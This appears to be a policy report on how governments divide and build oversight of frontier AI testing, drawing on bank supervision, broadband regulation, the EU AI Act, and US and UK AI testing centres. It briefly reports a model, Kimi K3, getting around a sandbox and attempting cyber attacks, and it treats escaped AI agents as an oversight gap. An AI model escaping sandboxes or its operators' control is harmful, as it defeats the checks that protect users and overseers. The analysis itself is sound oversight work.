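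In the example, two relaxed testers who each miss half the dangerous models together miss 25 per cent, while one careful tester misses 30 per cent. The pair loses its advantage once each tester misses more than about 55 per cent. Ting's results come from a theoretical model, not from observing agencies, so nobody knows how far real testers would slacken. But a health department that knows the NSA is examining an AI model might reasonably spend its own money elsewhere.

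The last column of the table shows how duplication burdens the companies. If 100 models come up for release and five are dangerous, a second tester with the power to block releases stops, on average, about one more dangerous model and holds up eight or nine more safe ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on how long a hold lasts. A week's delay while someone checks the alarm would do little harm, but a delay of several months could make a model obsolete.

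Contradictory rules also cost companies money. Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, found that American firms had higher costs and lower productivity, profits and growth when several federal agencies oversaw the same issue. Small firms were more likely to leave the industry, and new firms were less likely to enter. Inconsistency between agencies caused more of the harm than repetition did. They sorted the proposed rules, final rules and notices that federal agencies published from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics, then estimated each firm's exposure to fragmented oversight. In China, Xiong, Wang and colleagues, in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, also linked redundant agencies to higher compliance costs for contractors in public-private partnerships. These studies measure the cost of overlap to firms, not any accidents it may have prevented.

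Requiring both testers to agree that a model is dangerous would nearly eliminate false alarms, but it would let through 51 per cent of the dangerous models, far more than one tester would alone. Agencies that share a mandate often drift towards this rule because it avoids quarrels, but it removes the safety benefit of a second agency.

### Two examiners for the same bank

American bank supervision offers evidence of what happens when two agencies judge the same thing. A state-chartered bank has a state and a federal supervisor. The federal supervisor is the Federal Reserve if the bank belongs to the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). To reduce paperwork, the Riegle Act of 1994 encouraged the two to take turns examining the bank, usually every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (sound) to 5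 (in serious trouble), known as CAMELS after the six things it covers, such as capital, earnings and management.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) treats this rotation as close to an experiment. Banks could not choose who examined them next, so a systematic difference between successive ratings of the same bank had to come from the examiners. The study uses examination records from 1996 to 2010 and leaves out banks in poor condition, which did not rotate.

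Federal examiners were tougher than state examiners. They issued 62 per cent of all downgrades and 69 per cent of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, but 45 per cent of the upgrades. On average, a bank's rating got worse after a federal visit and then partly recovered after a state one. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, which depend most on the examiner's judgement. While a federal agency was in charge, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower returns. Some began adjusting their books in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived.

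Tougher examiners aren't necessarily better, so the economists looked at what happened to the banks later. States whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones had more bank failures, and their banks repaid less of the bailout money from the 2008 crisis. If the gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was one standard deviation wider, the bank was 40 per cent more likely to end up in severe distress. The economists accept that this doesn't prove leniency caused the failures. The abstract published in 2014, also titled *Inconsistent Regulators*, softens the 2013 draft's "adversely impacts" to "may adversely impact".

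State examiners were most lenient when the local economy was weak. A one-standard-deviation rise in local unemployment widened their gap with federal examiners by about half. States that spent more on training and had more experienced examiners were closer to the federal standard. The economists found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of jobs there, and fewer examiners moved on to the financial industry in the more lenient states. The leniency seems to have come from whose interests the agency looked after and how well it prepared its staff. That is more worrying for AI than corruption would be, because a commerce ministry in a slowdown could behave like a state banking department without anybody doing anything improper.

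The state supervisors' professional association, CSBS (2012), criticized an early draft. It wrote that state and federal examiners often worked together whoever was formally in charge, and that the economists were wrong to assume the harsher rating was the correct one. It described the relationship as a "productive tension". The point about cooperation is a weak objection, since working together should have made the ratings more alike and hidden part of the difference. CSBS made a better point about the biggest banks, which nearly brought down the financial system under federal supervision. Regulators never classed any of the largest banks that taxpayers rescued as a "problem". In November 2008 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises nationally chartered banks, still rated Citigroup's liquidity at 3, although his office was close to shutting its banks. An agency that is tough on small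 banks may be much gentler with very large ones, which matters for AI because all the leading developers are very large companies.

The economists also compared banks before and after the rotation began, and this comparison bears most directly on AI. Before the rotation, both supervisors examined a bank in each cycle, and the economists assume that the stricter view prevailed. Afterwards, state-chartered banks got better ratings than similar banks whose supervision had stayed the same, and they held slightly less capital. Both agencies kept their powers, but only one examined a bank in each cycle. So how an overlap is designed matters as much as whether it exists. If the NSA and Commerce's centre took turns testing new models, the government would save money but would probably get the more lenient tester's judgement half the time.

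### When the bank can choose

American banks can also leave a supervisor altogether by switching between state and national charters. Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, found that about a third of national banks with a rating of 3 got an upgrade at their next examination if they kept their charter, compared with roughly two thirds if they switched. For state banks, the figures were a third and a half. Because safer banks might be the ones that switch, he used differences in supervisors' fees, which lead some banks to switch for reasons unrelated to their health. Switching still raised the chance of a good rating to almost 100 per cent, whether banks moved to a state or a national charter. Banks that had switched also failed more often than other banks with the same rating.

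Colonial Bank, based in Alabama, changed regulators in 1997, 2003 and 2008. Before the last move, its national supervisor was preparing to downgrade it, and the supervisor believed this was why the bank left. The bank failed in 2009.

Some evidence favors letting firms choose their regulator. Rosen (2003), in *Is Three a Crowd?*, concluded that competition among federal bank regulators had benefits, partly because banks could escape examiners who wanted to avoid trouble. Some banks also switch regulators for ordinary reasons. Fifth Third Bank took a national charter because it operated in many states and preferred one examiner to several, according to the Richmond Fed's *Shopping for Bank Regulators*. Choice can discipline an overcautious regulator when the firm itself would suffer from a bad choice. It is riskier when most of the harm would fall on other people, as it would if an AI model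 helped someone make a weapon.

AI developers have even more freedom than banks, which must at least have a supervisor. A company can offer a model to the British institute, to Commerce's centre, to both or to neither. The Super Intelligence Force demands that developers hire outside auditors, which also lets each company pick its examiner. Competition for this business would reward testers more for speed and tact than for finding flaws.

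### Broadband, and a gap nobody planned

Two American agencies have fought for years over internet providers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive conduct by most businesses, but the law exempts "common carriers" such as telephone companies, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates. The FCC long classed broadband as an information service, which left the FTC free to act on it. In October 2014 the FTC sued AT&T for slowing down mobile customers who had paid for unlimited data. The following June, the FCC proposed to fine AT&T $100 million over much the same practice.

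In February 2015, the FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service. It wanted a firm legal basis for net neutrality, the rule that providers may not block or slow particular websites. The change also made broadband providers common carriers, which removed the FTC's power over their broadband business, including how they handled customers' data.

The FCC tried to fill the gap in October 2016 with its own privacy rules, which required providers to ask permission before using or sharing sensitive information such as browsing history. FTC staff had told the FCC that it was not ideal to put stricter rules on providers than on websites that collected the same kind of data. In spring 2017, before most of the rules had taken effect, Congress repealed them using a procedure that also barred the FCC from issuing substantially similar ones. From then until June 2018, the FTC could not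 act on broadband privacy and the FCC had no rules for it, though the FCC could still enforce an older legal duty that Congress had written for telephone companies. The FTC regained its power that June, when the FCC's next reclassification took effect.

AT&T also used the exemption in court. In August 2016 three appeals judges held that the FTC had no authority over a company with any common-carrier business, even over its other businesses. The full court reversed that decision in February 2018, and AT&T settled for $60 million in November 2019, five years after the FTC sued.

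This unintended gap in broadband privacy came from a reclassification meant for net neutrality, a vote in Congress against one set of rules, and an exemption written long before the internet. In December 2017, the FCC and FTC signed a memorandum that divided the work. The FCC would check that providers disclosed how they managed their networks, and the FTC would pursue those that broke their promises. But the memorandum could not settle how broadband was classified, which changed with the party in power. The FCC reclassified broadband again in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck that order down in January 2025.

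Definitions in frontier AI could work the same way. The NSA director decides which models are "covered", and the EU's AI Act mainly regulates models that a company puts on the market. If a law gave one agency covered models and another agency everything else, whoever controlled the definition would control the other agency's workload. China's rival game regulators fought over the word "publication" in 2009 for the same reason.

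### Europe's contests over the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, but member states oversee most products built with AI, such as hiring software. Each government had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one authority to check products on the market and one to approve the private bodies that certify them. Most governments missed the deadline, often because several agencies wanted the job or because domestic politics had stalled.

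The rival candidates were usually data protection authorities. In July 2024 their joint European board urged governments to choose them to oversee many high-risk uses of AI, citing their experience and independence. Italy's government preferred its digital agency and its national cybersecurity agency. The Italian data protection authority had already told parliament that it was the natural choice, because the Act requires especially independent supervision for uses such as policing and both agencies answer to the government. The Commission made a similar point about independence when it reviewed the Italian bill. Parliament nevertheless kept the government's choice in the law it passed in September 2025.

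German data protection authorities made the same claim in 2024. The government's draft law instead gave the central role to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms, energy and post. The Dutch data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate avoided such a contest by writing a joint proposal. Under it, sector inspectors would supervise AI in their own fields, and the two authorities would coordinate them. Ireland named 15 authorities in September 2025 and planned a central office to bring them together.

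A company that sells one hiring tool across Europe could therefore face a network regulator in Germany and a cybersecurity agency in Italy, with different priorities. State and federal bank examiners differ in a similar way. A developer might launch first where it expects the most lenient interpretation of the rules. While governments argued, companies in several countries also had duties under the Act, but there was no national authority to enforce them.

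Frontier models mostly escaped this because the Act gave them one enforcer from the start. If a national authority investigating a product cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model, the Act also lets the authority ask the Commission's AI Office to obtain it. The office then has 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant. This procedure is modest, but the broadband agencies had nothing like it when the boundary between them moved.

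### When overlap protects and when it paralyses

Overlap between agencies is most useful when testing what a model can do. Two agencies should test the same model at the same time, using different methods, and a warning from either should be enough to pause and investigate. American bank examiners worked roughly this way before 1994. Sharing the final decision is much riskier. If both agencies must agree before acting, the more lenient one prevails, and if each can issue its own orders, a company may receive contradictory instructions, as NetEase did in 2009. One named official should therefore decide within a fixed time and explain in writing any decision to override a warning. That would keep the benefit of a second tester without letting every false alarm become a long ban.

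A coordinator can help with the rest. The law article *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* finds that coordination tools can cut costs and improve expertise while preserving useful competition between agencies, and that their benefits will often justify the effort. But a coordinator needs enough rank to settle disputes, which CAC lacked for years in its fight with the police over data protection. In the United States, only the White House outranks every agency involved, but it is also the office most able to suppress an unwelcome result. A law giving each tester the right to report to Congress would reduce that danger, though classified findings would still reach only a few members.

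American agencies currently overlap in the wrong places. Several work on cyber risks, but none is responsible for an AI agent that escapes its operator's control. Another cyber tester would add a little safety and more false alarms. Giving one agency a clear duty to handle escaped agents would fill a gap like the one the FCC and the FTC left in broadband privacy.

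## Which arrangements build technical competence

An agency that shares oversight of frontier AI, or has only recently gained it, could lose the job in the next reorganisation. If that risk discourages the agency from learning how to test models, a government that wants technical competence should give one agency a secure mandate. Others think the risk of losing the job to a rival motivates an agency to learn.

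### Why officials become experts

*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty 2007) makes the clearest formal case for job security. It models a legislature and one official over two periods. In each period the legislature sets the official's discretion, meaning how far the official may move policy from the legislature's default. An official who makes the effort to learn the subject will know what a policy would do before choosing it. Some officials, the "zealots", care about policy, while the "slackers" care only about their pay, and private employers offer more.

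Slackers never learn the subject, because it does nothing for their pay, and they leave after one period. In simplified notation, a zealot learns it if

G + p × (F − W) > c

Here c is the cost of learning, G is the immediate benefit of better-informed choices, and p is the chance that the zealot can stay in the job. F is how much better she expects later policy to be if she makes it herself rather than leaving it to a successor, and W is the pay she gives up by staying. If F is larger than W, a more secure job makes her willing to bear a higher cost of learning.

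Job security isn't enough by itself. F is large only if the legislature gives experts more discretion, and a sensible legislature gives none to an official who knows no more than it does. The model therefore has only two stable outcomes: either politicians withhold discretion, nobody learns and everybody leaves, or zealots become experts and bend policy somewhat towards their own views. Neutral officials become experts in neither, so a government that wants competent AI testers should probably expect them to have opinions about AI safety.

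This helps explain why the gap between expertise and authority in Washington and Beijing is hard to close. Ministers see little reason to empower an agency that cannot test models, and without authority the agency has little reason to build expertise.

The argument covers only knowledge that loses value outside the job, because the market already rewards skills people can use elsewhere. A researcher who can design a test for hacking ability can sell that skill to an AI company at any time. The government only has to persuade her to come and stay, not to learn the skill, so W is the biggest problem. The agency must build the rest itself, including secure facilities, classified benchmarks, working relations with developers, and officials who can turn a test result into a decision.

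### A team that costs 10 and is worth 16

Gailmard and Patty's model concerns a person's job, but similar reasoning applies to an agency's mandate. Suppose a testing team costs 10 to build and is worth 16 to the agency if it keeps the mandate, and nothing if it doesn't. The agency will build the team only if its chance of keeping the mandate is at least 62.5 per cent. At 90 per cent, the team's expected value is 14.4, but at 50 per cent it is 8, which is less than the cost. If two agencies each had a 50 per cent chance, neither would build a team, although one team would be worth more to the country than it costs.

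People who favour rivalry would object that the 50 per cent is not fixed, since an agency can improve its chances by becoming good at the job. If building the team raises the agency's chance from 50 to 90 per cent, it will build. If the team raises the chance only to 60 per cent, the expected value is 9.6, less than the cost of 10, and it won't. But two equal rivals cannot both have a 90 per cent chance. If both build, each is back at 50 per cent and expects 8, which is also less than the cost.

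| Situation | Expected value of the team | Does the agency spend 10? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of keeping the mandate | 14.4 | Yes |
| 50% chance | 8 | No |
| Building raises the chance from 50% to 90% | 14.4 | Yes |
| Building raises the chance from 50% to 60% | 9.6 | No |
| Two equal rivals both build | 8 each | No |
| 50% chance, but the team is worth 8 even without the mandate | 12 | Yes |

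The last row describes an agency like the NSA, whose testers could go back to studying foreign hackers if it lost its role in AI. It can therefore invest even when that role is uncertain. Commerce's testing centre, CAISI, has no other work for its testers, so uncertainty about its role should harm it more.

The argument between the two camps therefore depends on whether leaders award mandates based on competence, and in most contests over the internet and AI they have not. China's leaders chose a propaganda office over the telecoms ministry, and Brazil's legislators chose the data protection authority over Anatel. In Washington in May 2026, Commerce and the security officials were competing for the president's attention, and no public report suggests that either side hired many testers to strengthen its claim. If leaders choose agencies based on trust or purpose, rival agencies will invest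 in whatever impresses those leaders.

### What CAC gained, and what it still borrows

CAC at first looks like good evidence for security. In its early years it relied on staff on loan from other ministries, who presumably expected to return, and it did little technical work of its own. The 2018 reform then gave it the centre that runs CNCERT, the emergency response team, which has branches in every mainland province.

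But the reform moved existing engineers to CAC. MIIT had supervised the centre for years while sharing cyber policy with the police and others, so the expertise developed under the divided system. The centre's staff know how to detect network attacks and filter foreign websites, which helps with incidents but is of little use for judging whether a model could design a pathogen.

DigiChina, writing just after the reform, expected CAC to build up its technical and cybersecurity work until it matched the content side. It said that choosing a next director with a technical or security background would signal a change of priorities. Zhuang Rongwen, who took over that summer, came from the Propaganda Department. DigiChina also thought that CNCERT's closeness to the Party leadership could make it harder for the team to work with emergency teams in other countries, which often cooperate even when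 their governments are on bad terms.

CAC relies heavily on outside organizations for technical work on AI. Companies run or pay for the tests in its filing system. Even TC260, the standards committee CAC guides, has its secretariat in an electronics standards institute that belongs to MIIT. Two of the main testing bodies, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, are also outside CAC.

There is no public count of the CAC officials who examine AI models, and little evidence of their skills. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2022 that officials who met ByteDance about its recommendation algorithm showed little grasp of the technical details, and that the company's staff resorted to metaphors. Officials have handled many more filings since then and have surely learned from them. The filing figures suggest what kind of work they do. CAC cleared almost 500 services in the first ten months of 2026,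 or two to three per working day. If each review took one person a week, about a dozen people could keep up. A team of that size could check documents and try out a chatbot, but could not test hundreds of models for dangerous abilities.

A secure mandate seems to have made CAC good at the job its leaders gave it, which was running a filing system and controlling content. It didn't lead CAC to develop skills nobody had asked for.

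The institutes outside CAC give the rivalry view some support. Several that hoped to become China's AI safety institute ran evaluations, and they continued after the government settled for an association. Their work also had other uses, such as research papers and advice to developers, which puts them in the last row of the table. It is therefore hard to tell how much of their effort was due to the contest.

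### Mergers in Britain, the United States and South Korea

Consolidation elsewhere has had mixed effects on expertise. The most encouraging case is Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. At the end of 2003 it replaced five bodies that had separately regulated television, radio, telecoms, the radio spectrum and broadcasting standards. Ofcom's staff are not civil servants, so it can set their pay, and fees from the companies it regulates cover much of its budget. Parliament has given it new duties several times, including regulating postal services in 2011.

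The online safety regime is a real example of the 90 per cent case. In 2020 ministers announced that Ofcom would enforce a planned law on harmful online content. By the time the law passed in October 2023, Ofcom had recruited more than 300 people for the work, some of them from large technology companies. It could hire early because the ministers' promise made it confident of getting the job, and its freedom over pay helped it to recruit. If agencies had competed for the role until the law passed, Britain would probably have had no one ready to enforce it. The 2003 merger mattered less directly, mainly by producing a regulator large enough to be the obvious choice.

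The US Department of Homeland Security shows the risk of merging agencies in a hurry. In 2003 it absorbed all or part of 22 agencies, with about 170,000 employees by the White House estimate that Gailmard and Patty cite. After arguing over whether these employees would keep their civil service protection, Congress let the department write its own personnel rules. Unions sued, the courts blocked important parts of the new system, and the department eventually abandoned it. As a result, staff could not be sure for several years how secure their jobs were.

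*Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) argues that President Bush first opposed the Department of Homeland Security, then proposed one much larger than anybody else had suggested, because he did not want to lose a big fight in Congress and because a large merger served domestic aims unrelated to terrorism. Agencies such as the Coast Guard received new security duties without matching budgets, so they had to take money from older work the administration cared about less, such as protecting the marine environment. The paper argues that the merger also hurt homeland security, because the upheaval took time and attention the agencies needed for it.

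The argument about Bush's motives is hard to prove, but the harm to expertise did not depend on them. The previously independent Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) lost some of its disaster preparedness work to other parts of the Department of Homeland Security. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, a House committee found that both FEMA and the department had lacked enough trained and experienced staff. In 2006, Congress returned the preparedness work to FEMA and barred the department from moving FEMA's functions elsewhere. In effect, Congress decided that FEMA needed a secure mandate within the merged department.

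An AI testing centre could suffer the same way if a government moved it into a larger department and told it to cover more risks on the same budget. The Commerce centre has already come close to this without moving. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, the administration's AI Action Plan gave the centre seventeen tasks.

South Korea is the best example of a regulator whose mandate kept changing. In 2008 the government merged the broadcasting regulator with much of the information ministry to create the Korea Communications Commission. In 2013 a new president moved telecoms policy and much of the oversight of pay television to a new science ministry. The commission kept responsibility for the main broadcasters and consumer protection, but lost its powers over personal data in 2020. In October 2025 the National Assembly abolished it and set up the Broadcasting Media Communications Commission,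 which took pay television back from the ministry.

An engineer who joined the commission in 2008 might have had two more employers by 2025 while working on the same subject. The 2013 split also divided one technical specialism, with the commission keeping broadcasters' radio frequencies and the ministry taking over mobile operators'. The two bodies then argued for about two years over a band that both industries wanted. This does not prove that Korean regulators became less skilled. The country had some of the world's best broadband throughout, which suggests that a capable industry and ministry can make up for an unstable regulator. This is less reassuring for AI safety, because a regulator cannot expect the industry to supply the skill needed to find fault with its own models.

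### Two testing centres in the same kind of host

The Commerce Department's centre and Britain's AI Security Institute make a useful comparison because their governments announced both in November 2023, placed them in similar departments and gave them no legal powers over companies. The British institute has still become much larger.

| | CAISSI, United States | AI Security Institute, Britain |
|---|---|---|
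| Yearly budget | $10 million, or about $15 million with a federal loan | £66 million |
| Staff | About 30 | More than 100 technical staff, plus others |
| Pay | Ordinary federal scale ended at about $195,000 in 2025; special authorities allow more | £65,000 to £145,000 for most offers |
| Who can apply | US citizens | Possibly any nationality, subject to vetting |
| Computing power | No public figure | Priority access to national facilities worth over £1.5 billion |
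| Access to models | Before release, if the company agrees | Before release, if the company agrees |
| Recruitment | None of its six teams hiring at the end of September 2026 | Eight listings, half of them invitations to express interest |

The budget comparison depends on which money is counted. ABC News puts the British institute's budget at eight times the American one, counting only the money that Congress provides. Transformer puts it at almost six times, because it also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Both ratios omit NSA and Energy Department spending on AI testing, so they exaggerate the gap between the two governments.

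The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated the centre's funding needs by pricing its tasks and talking to people at evaluation organisations. A limited version that runs basic tests would cost $26 million a year. Doing everything in the AI Action Plan would cost $84 million. The president requested $27 million for the centre in the 2027 budget.

Even $84 million may be too low, for two reasons. IFP assumes that most tests will run for many years before they need major updates, but models have been outgrowing tests within months. It also allows only about $6 million for computing power, or 8 per cent of the cost of staff and overheads. The British institute has since warned developers and policymakers that cheap tests can underestimate what a model can do in a cyber attack (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A model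 that fails to break into a network in an hour may succeed if given a week. A poorly funded tester may therefore report that a dangerous model is safe, which is worse than leaving it untested if ministers believe the report.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the institute another £120 million but gives no timescale. Spread over three years, the money would raise the institute's yearly budget by about 60%.

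Pay explains less of the difference than one might expect. The top British salary, about $190,000, is close to the top of the ordinary American scale, and both are far below what leading AI companies offer. The British institute does make more use of its freedom over pay. The highest salary advertised for the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* post combines £74,605 in base pay with a technical allowance of £70,395, which takes the job outside the normal civil service framework for digital specialists. The advertisement also offers access to pre-release models, freedom to publish and direct lines to the prime minister's office. In Gailmard and Patty's terms, Britain narrows W a little with the allowance and raises F by showing recruits that the government will use their work.

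The arrangement seems to work. The institute grew from dozens to hundreds of staff in two years, according to CAIF, a foundation for research on cooperation between AI systems. CAIF has just hired one of the institute's strategists as its chief executive. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with attracting top technical people despite paying less than the private sector, and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models came out.

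The American centre can attract committed people too. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led model alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that many consider its technical talent among the strongest in Washington. But it recruits only citizens, and a large share of AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. Its security work is a reason for the restriction, but the British institute also does secret work and vets people instead, normally after five years' residence.

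### Losing people

The American centre's troubles began in February 2025, when it was about fifteen months old. Fortune (2025) relayed reports that the Trump administration was about to fire as many as 500 of the roughly 3,400 people at NIST, the centre's parent institute. The plan targeted employees on probation, whom the government can dismiss more easily. Axios (2025) reported that most of the centre's staff were still on probation because the centre was new. American employment rules therefore gave the centre's staff the least job security when they had the most to learn.

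NIST then fired far fewer people than the reported plan called for, but experienced staff left in other ways. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the head of NIST's Computer Security Division was leaving, along with two of his group leaders and about ten others. That division is a separate unit, but AI testers would look there for colleagues who know how to validate security products.

ABC News reports departures from the centre but gives no number, so outsiders can't say what share of its testers it has lost. Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took charge of the centre on top of his existing job after its second director of 2026 left in July. Reuters reported that the White House plans to take over three senior officials, which would affect about a tenth of the centre's staff. All six of the centre's teams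 were closed to applicants at the end of September, so it had no obvious way to replace anyone who left.

The centre can still do technical work, at least with help. In a letter, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, cites a joint test that the centre and the British institute ran in July on Kimi K3, the Chinese model that later got around a sandbox. According to the result he quotes, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out cyber attacks (Khanna, 2026). Sharing tests lets a small team do more, but it also means that the United States partly depends on British staff and money to examine a Chinese model.

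### What matters more than the host

The British and American centres began with much the same kind of host, so the type of host cannot explain why they diverged. One pair of institutions is weak evidence, and Britain had more reason to build up its centre because it has fewer other agencies able to test models. Still, the comparison is consistent with the mergers, where the results depended more on what governments did after choosing a host.

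Steady funding probably matters most. It pays for staff and computing power, and a commitment of several years gives recruits reason to expect that the job will still exist once they have learned it. The British institute advertises "long-term resourcing commitments" alongside its yearly budget. Its mandate is no more secure in law than the American centre's, but its staff have better grounds for expecting it to last. A loan that runs out after two years gives recruits reason to expect that the job will end.

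The next factor is freedom to hire. Ofcom and the British institute can both pay outside the normal civil service scales, and the institute can consider foreign candidates. A host that insists on standard grades and lengthy recruitment will struggle to hire even with a generous budget, because the few people who can do the work have other offers. Borrowing staff is a poor substitute. IFP suggests that other agencies could temporarily lend staff to the American centre, but doubts that such measures would support even a limited centre, and CAC's early years support that doubt.

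Access to models matters as much as staff, but neither centre can guarantee it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the British institute's way of working has been under threat because it relies on companies' goodwill. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. A legal right to test models would make it safer to invest in a team, because a company could no longer make the team useless by withholding its next model.

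The choice of agency matters when the necessary knowledge is secret, as it is for nuclear weapons and foreign hackers. But the Energy Department and the NSA can stay expert without overseeing all of frontier AI safety. The Energy Department can be confident of keeping its tests of AI models for nuclear risks because no other agency could take them over. A government can give several agencies the same confidence by dividing the risks clearly between them, so Gailmard and Patty's argument supports settled mandates more than it supports a single agency.

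Congress has so far considered making the American centre permanent without funding enough testers. A draft bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would authorise $100 million for the centre, but it has not advanced as a whole. The narrower bill that the House science committee approved in June would write the centre into law with $20 million, the most House rules allowed the committee to offer. That is less than the $26 million IFP thinks even a limited centre needs.

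## Whether one agency can both promote and police an industry

The bill that the House science committee approved would leave the American testing centre inside the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business grow. Britain's institute also sits in a department that promotes AI, and China's leaders tell the NDRC and MIIT both to speed AI up and to keep it safe. An agency in this position could become very good at testing models and still hesitate to act on a result that would slow the industry.

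### Growth is easier to count than safety

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain the problem through schools. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores have a reason to drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which nobody can score. In a simple version of their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks and tires at the same rate on either. Pay is a fixed sum plus

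a × (measured result of task 1) + b × (measured result of task 2)

If an hour's work adds as much to one result as to the other, the worker does both tasks only when their bonus rates, a for task 1 and b for task 2, are equal. If nobody can measure task 2, b is zero, and any positive a leads the worker to do only task 1. The employer may then do best by paying a flat salary and relying on the effort people make without a bonus.

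Governments rarely pay officials by results, but officials still care about their next job. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) study this motive in government agencies in *The economics of career concerns, part II*. They find that giving an agency several missions weakens its officials' incentives, especially when outsiders cannot tell which missions it is really pursuing.

Suppose an official has 20 spare hours a week and wants a promotion, which she gets only if her office meets its investment target and no serious AI accident happens that year. If she spends the hours courting investors, her chance of meeting the target rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If she spends them checking models, the chance of an accident falls from 2 to 1 per cent. Courting investors gives her a 78 per cent chance of promotion (0.8 × 0.98), and checking models gives her just under 50 per cent (0.5 × 0.99). She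 will court investors, even though an accident would rule out her promotion.

Checking models would be better for the country than courting investors if an accident cost £50 billion and meeting the target were worth £500 million. Checking would then save £500 million a year on average, while courting investors would bring in £150 million. The minister could not use the accident record to correct the official's choice afterwards, because in most years there would be no accident whichever she chose.

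Holmstrom and Milgrom propose putting the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another, which is the economic case for splitting an agency. The split stops the work of promoting growth from drawing effort away from safety, but the safety official's results are still hard to measure, so she needs another reason to work hard. Dewatripont and his colleagues suggest professional standards, which can give an agency a sense of mission.

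### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety, according to NRC's *History*. Two years later, a group of companies asked to build a fast breeder reactor near Detroit, a much more complicated design than the usual water-cooled reactor. The AEC's safety advisers reported that they did not have enough information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public.

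The NRC's *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1962* describes how the AEC handled the application. While it was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the ground-breaking. The commissioners voted three to one to grant the permit, on condition that the companies settle the safety questions before starting the reactor. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily do this, but said that waiting might "delay a very important program". The AEC also refused to show the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted after loose metal blocked the coolant, though nobody was hurt.

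By the late 1960s, utilities were ordering reactors so large that the building around them might not contain a melted core. Safety now depended on emergency cooling, which engineers had hardly tested. The AEC nevertheless moved money from cooling research to the fast breeder programme. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho simulated a burst pipe on a small model, and about 90 per cent of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model core was only nine inches long and differed from a real one in many ways, so the result was worrying but not conclusive. The AEC, whose chairman was then asking President Nixon to back the breeder, withheld the result from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. It then published interim safety rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem.

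The NRC's historians conclude that the AEC found "tangible signs of progress" more compelling than "more ethereal safety issues", which is close to what the economists' model predicts. They don't think the AEC was careless. It wrote its early rules from the best science available and required backup equipment. Political pressure also played a part, as the same congressional committee kept pressing the AEC to go faster and threatened to make it build reactors itself if private companies didn't.

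After the Detroit case, the committee's staff had considered a separate regulator but advised against it, mainly because qualified people would be hard to recruit for purely regulatory work. In 1957 Congress instead tried to make the process more open by requiring that the safety advisers' reports be public and that every reactor application have a hearing. The AEC still withheld the Idaho results 14 years later.

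Congress finally split the AEC in the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, which found it in the public interest to separate licensing from the agency's other work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a new energy research agency opened on 19 January 1975, and the research agency became part of the Energy Department in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

The split did not change attitudes quickly, partly because the AEC's regulatory staff became the NRC's staff. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, and that it had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The NRC later became much stricter, but it is hard to say how much of that was due to the split rather than the accident.

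### The agency that sold the drilling leases

From 1982 the Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, sold leases to drill for oil and gas at sea, regulated the drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and spilling several million barrels of oil. Within about a month the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, said the agency's "three distinct and conflicting missions" had to be divided. A revenue office opened that October, and a year later separate bureaus took over leasing and safety.

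Between 2000 and 2007, staff at one Louisiana office accepted hunting trips, meals and tickets to sports events from companies they regulated. One employee explained that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies and grown up in the same towns. The inspectors' friendships with people in the industry did not depend on the agency's other duties, so splitting the agency could not end them.

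Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2012), a dissertation on American regulators published as a book in 2017, rejects much of Salazar's explanation. Critics had argued that an agency that collects oil revenue will not want to restrict drilling. But the revenue staff mostly worked in Colorado, more than a thousand miles from the Gulf, and had different skills and computer systems from the offshore staff. Congress also let the agency keep some lease income to fund its offshore work, which looked like an incentive to go easy on drillers. Carrigan points out that this money came from leases not yet producing oil, so if anything it rewarded the agency for holding production back.

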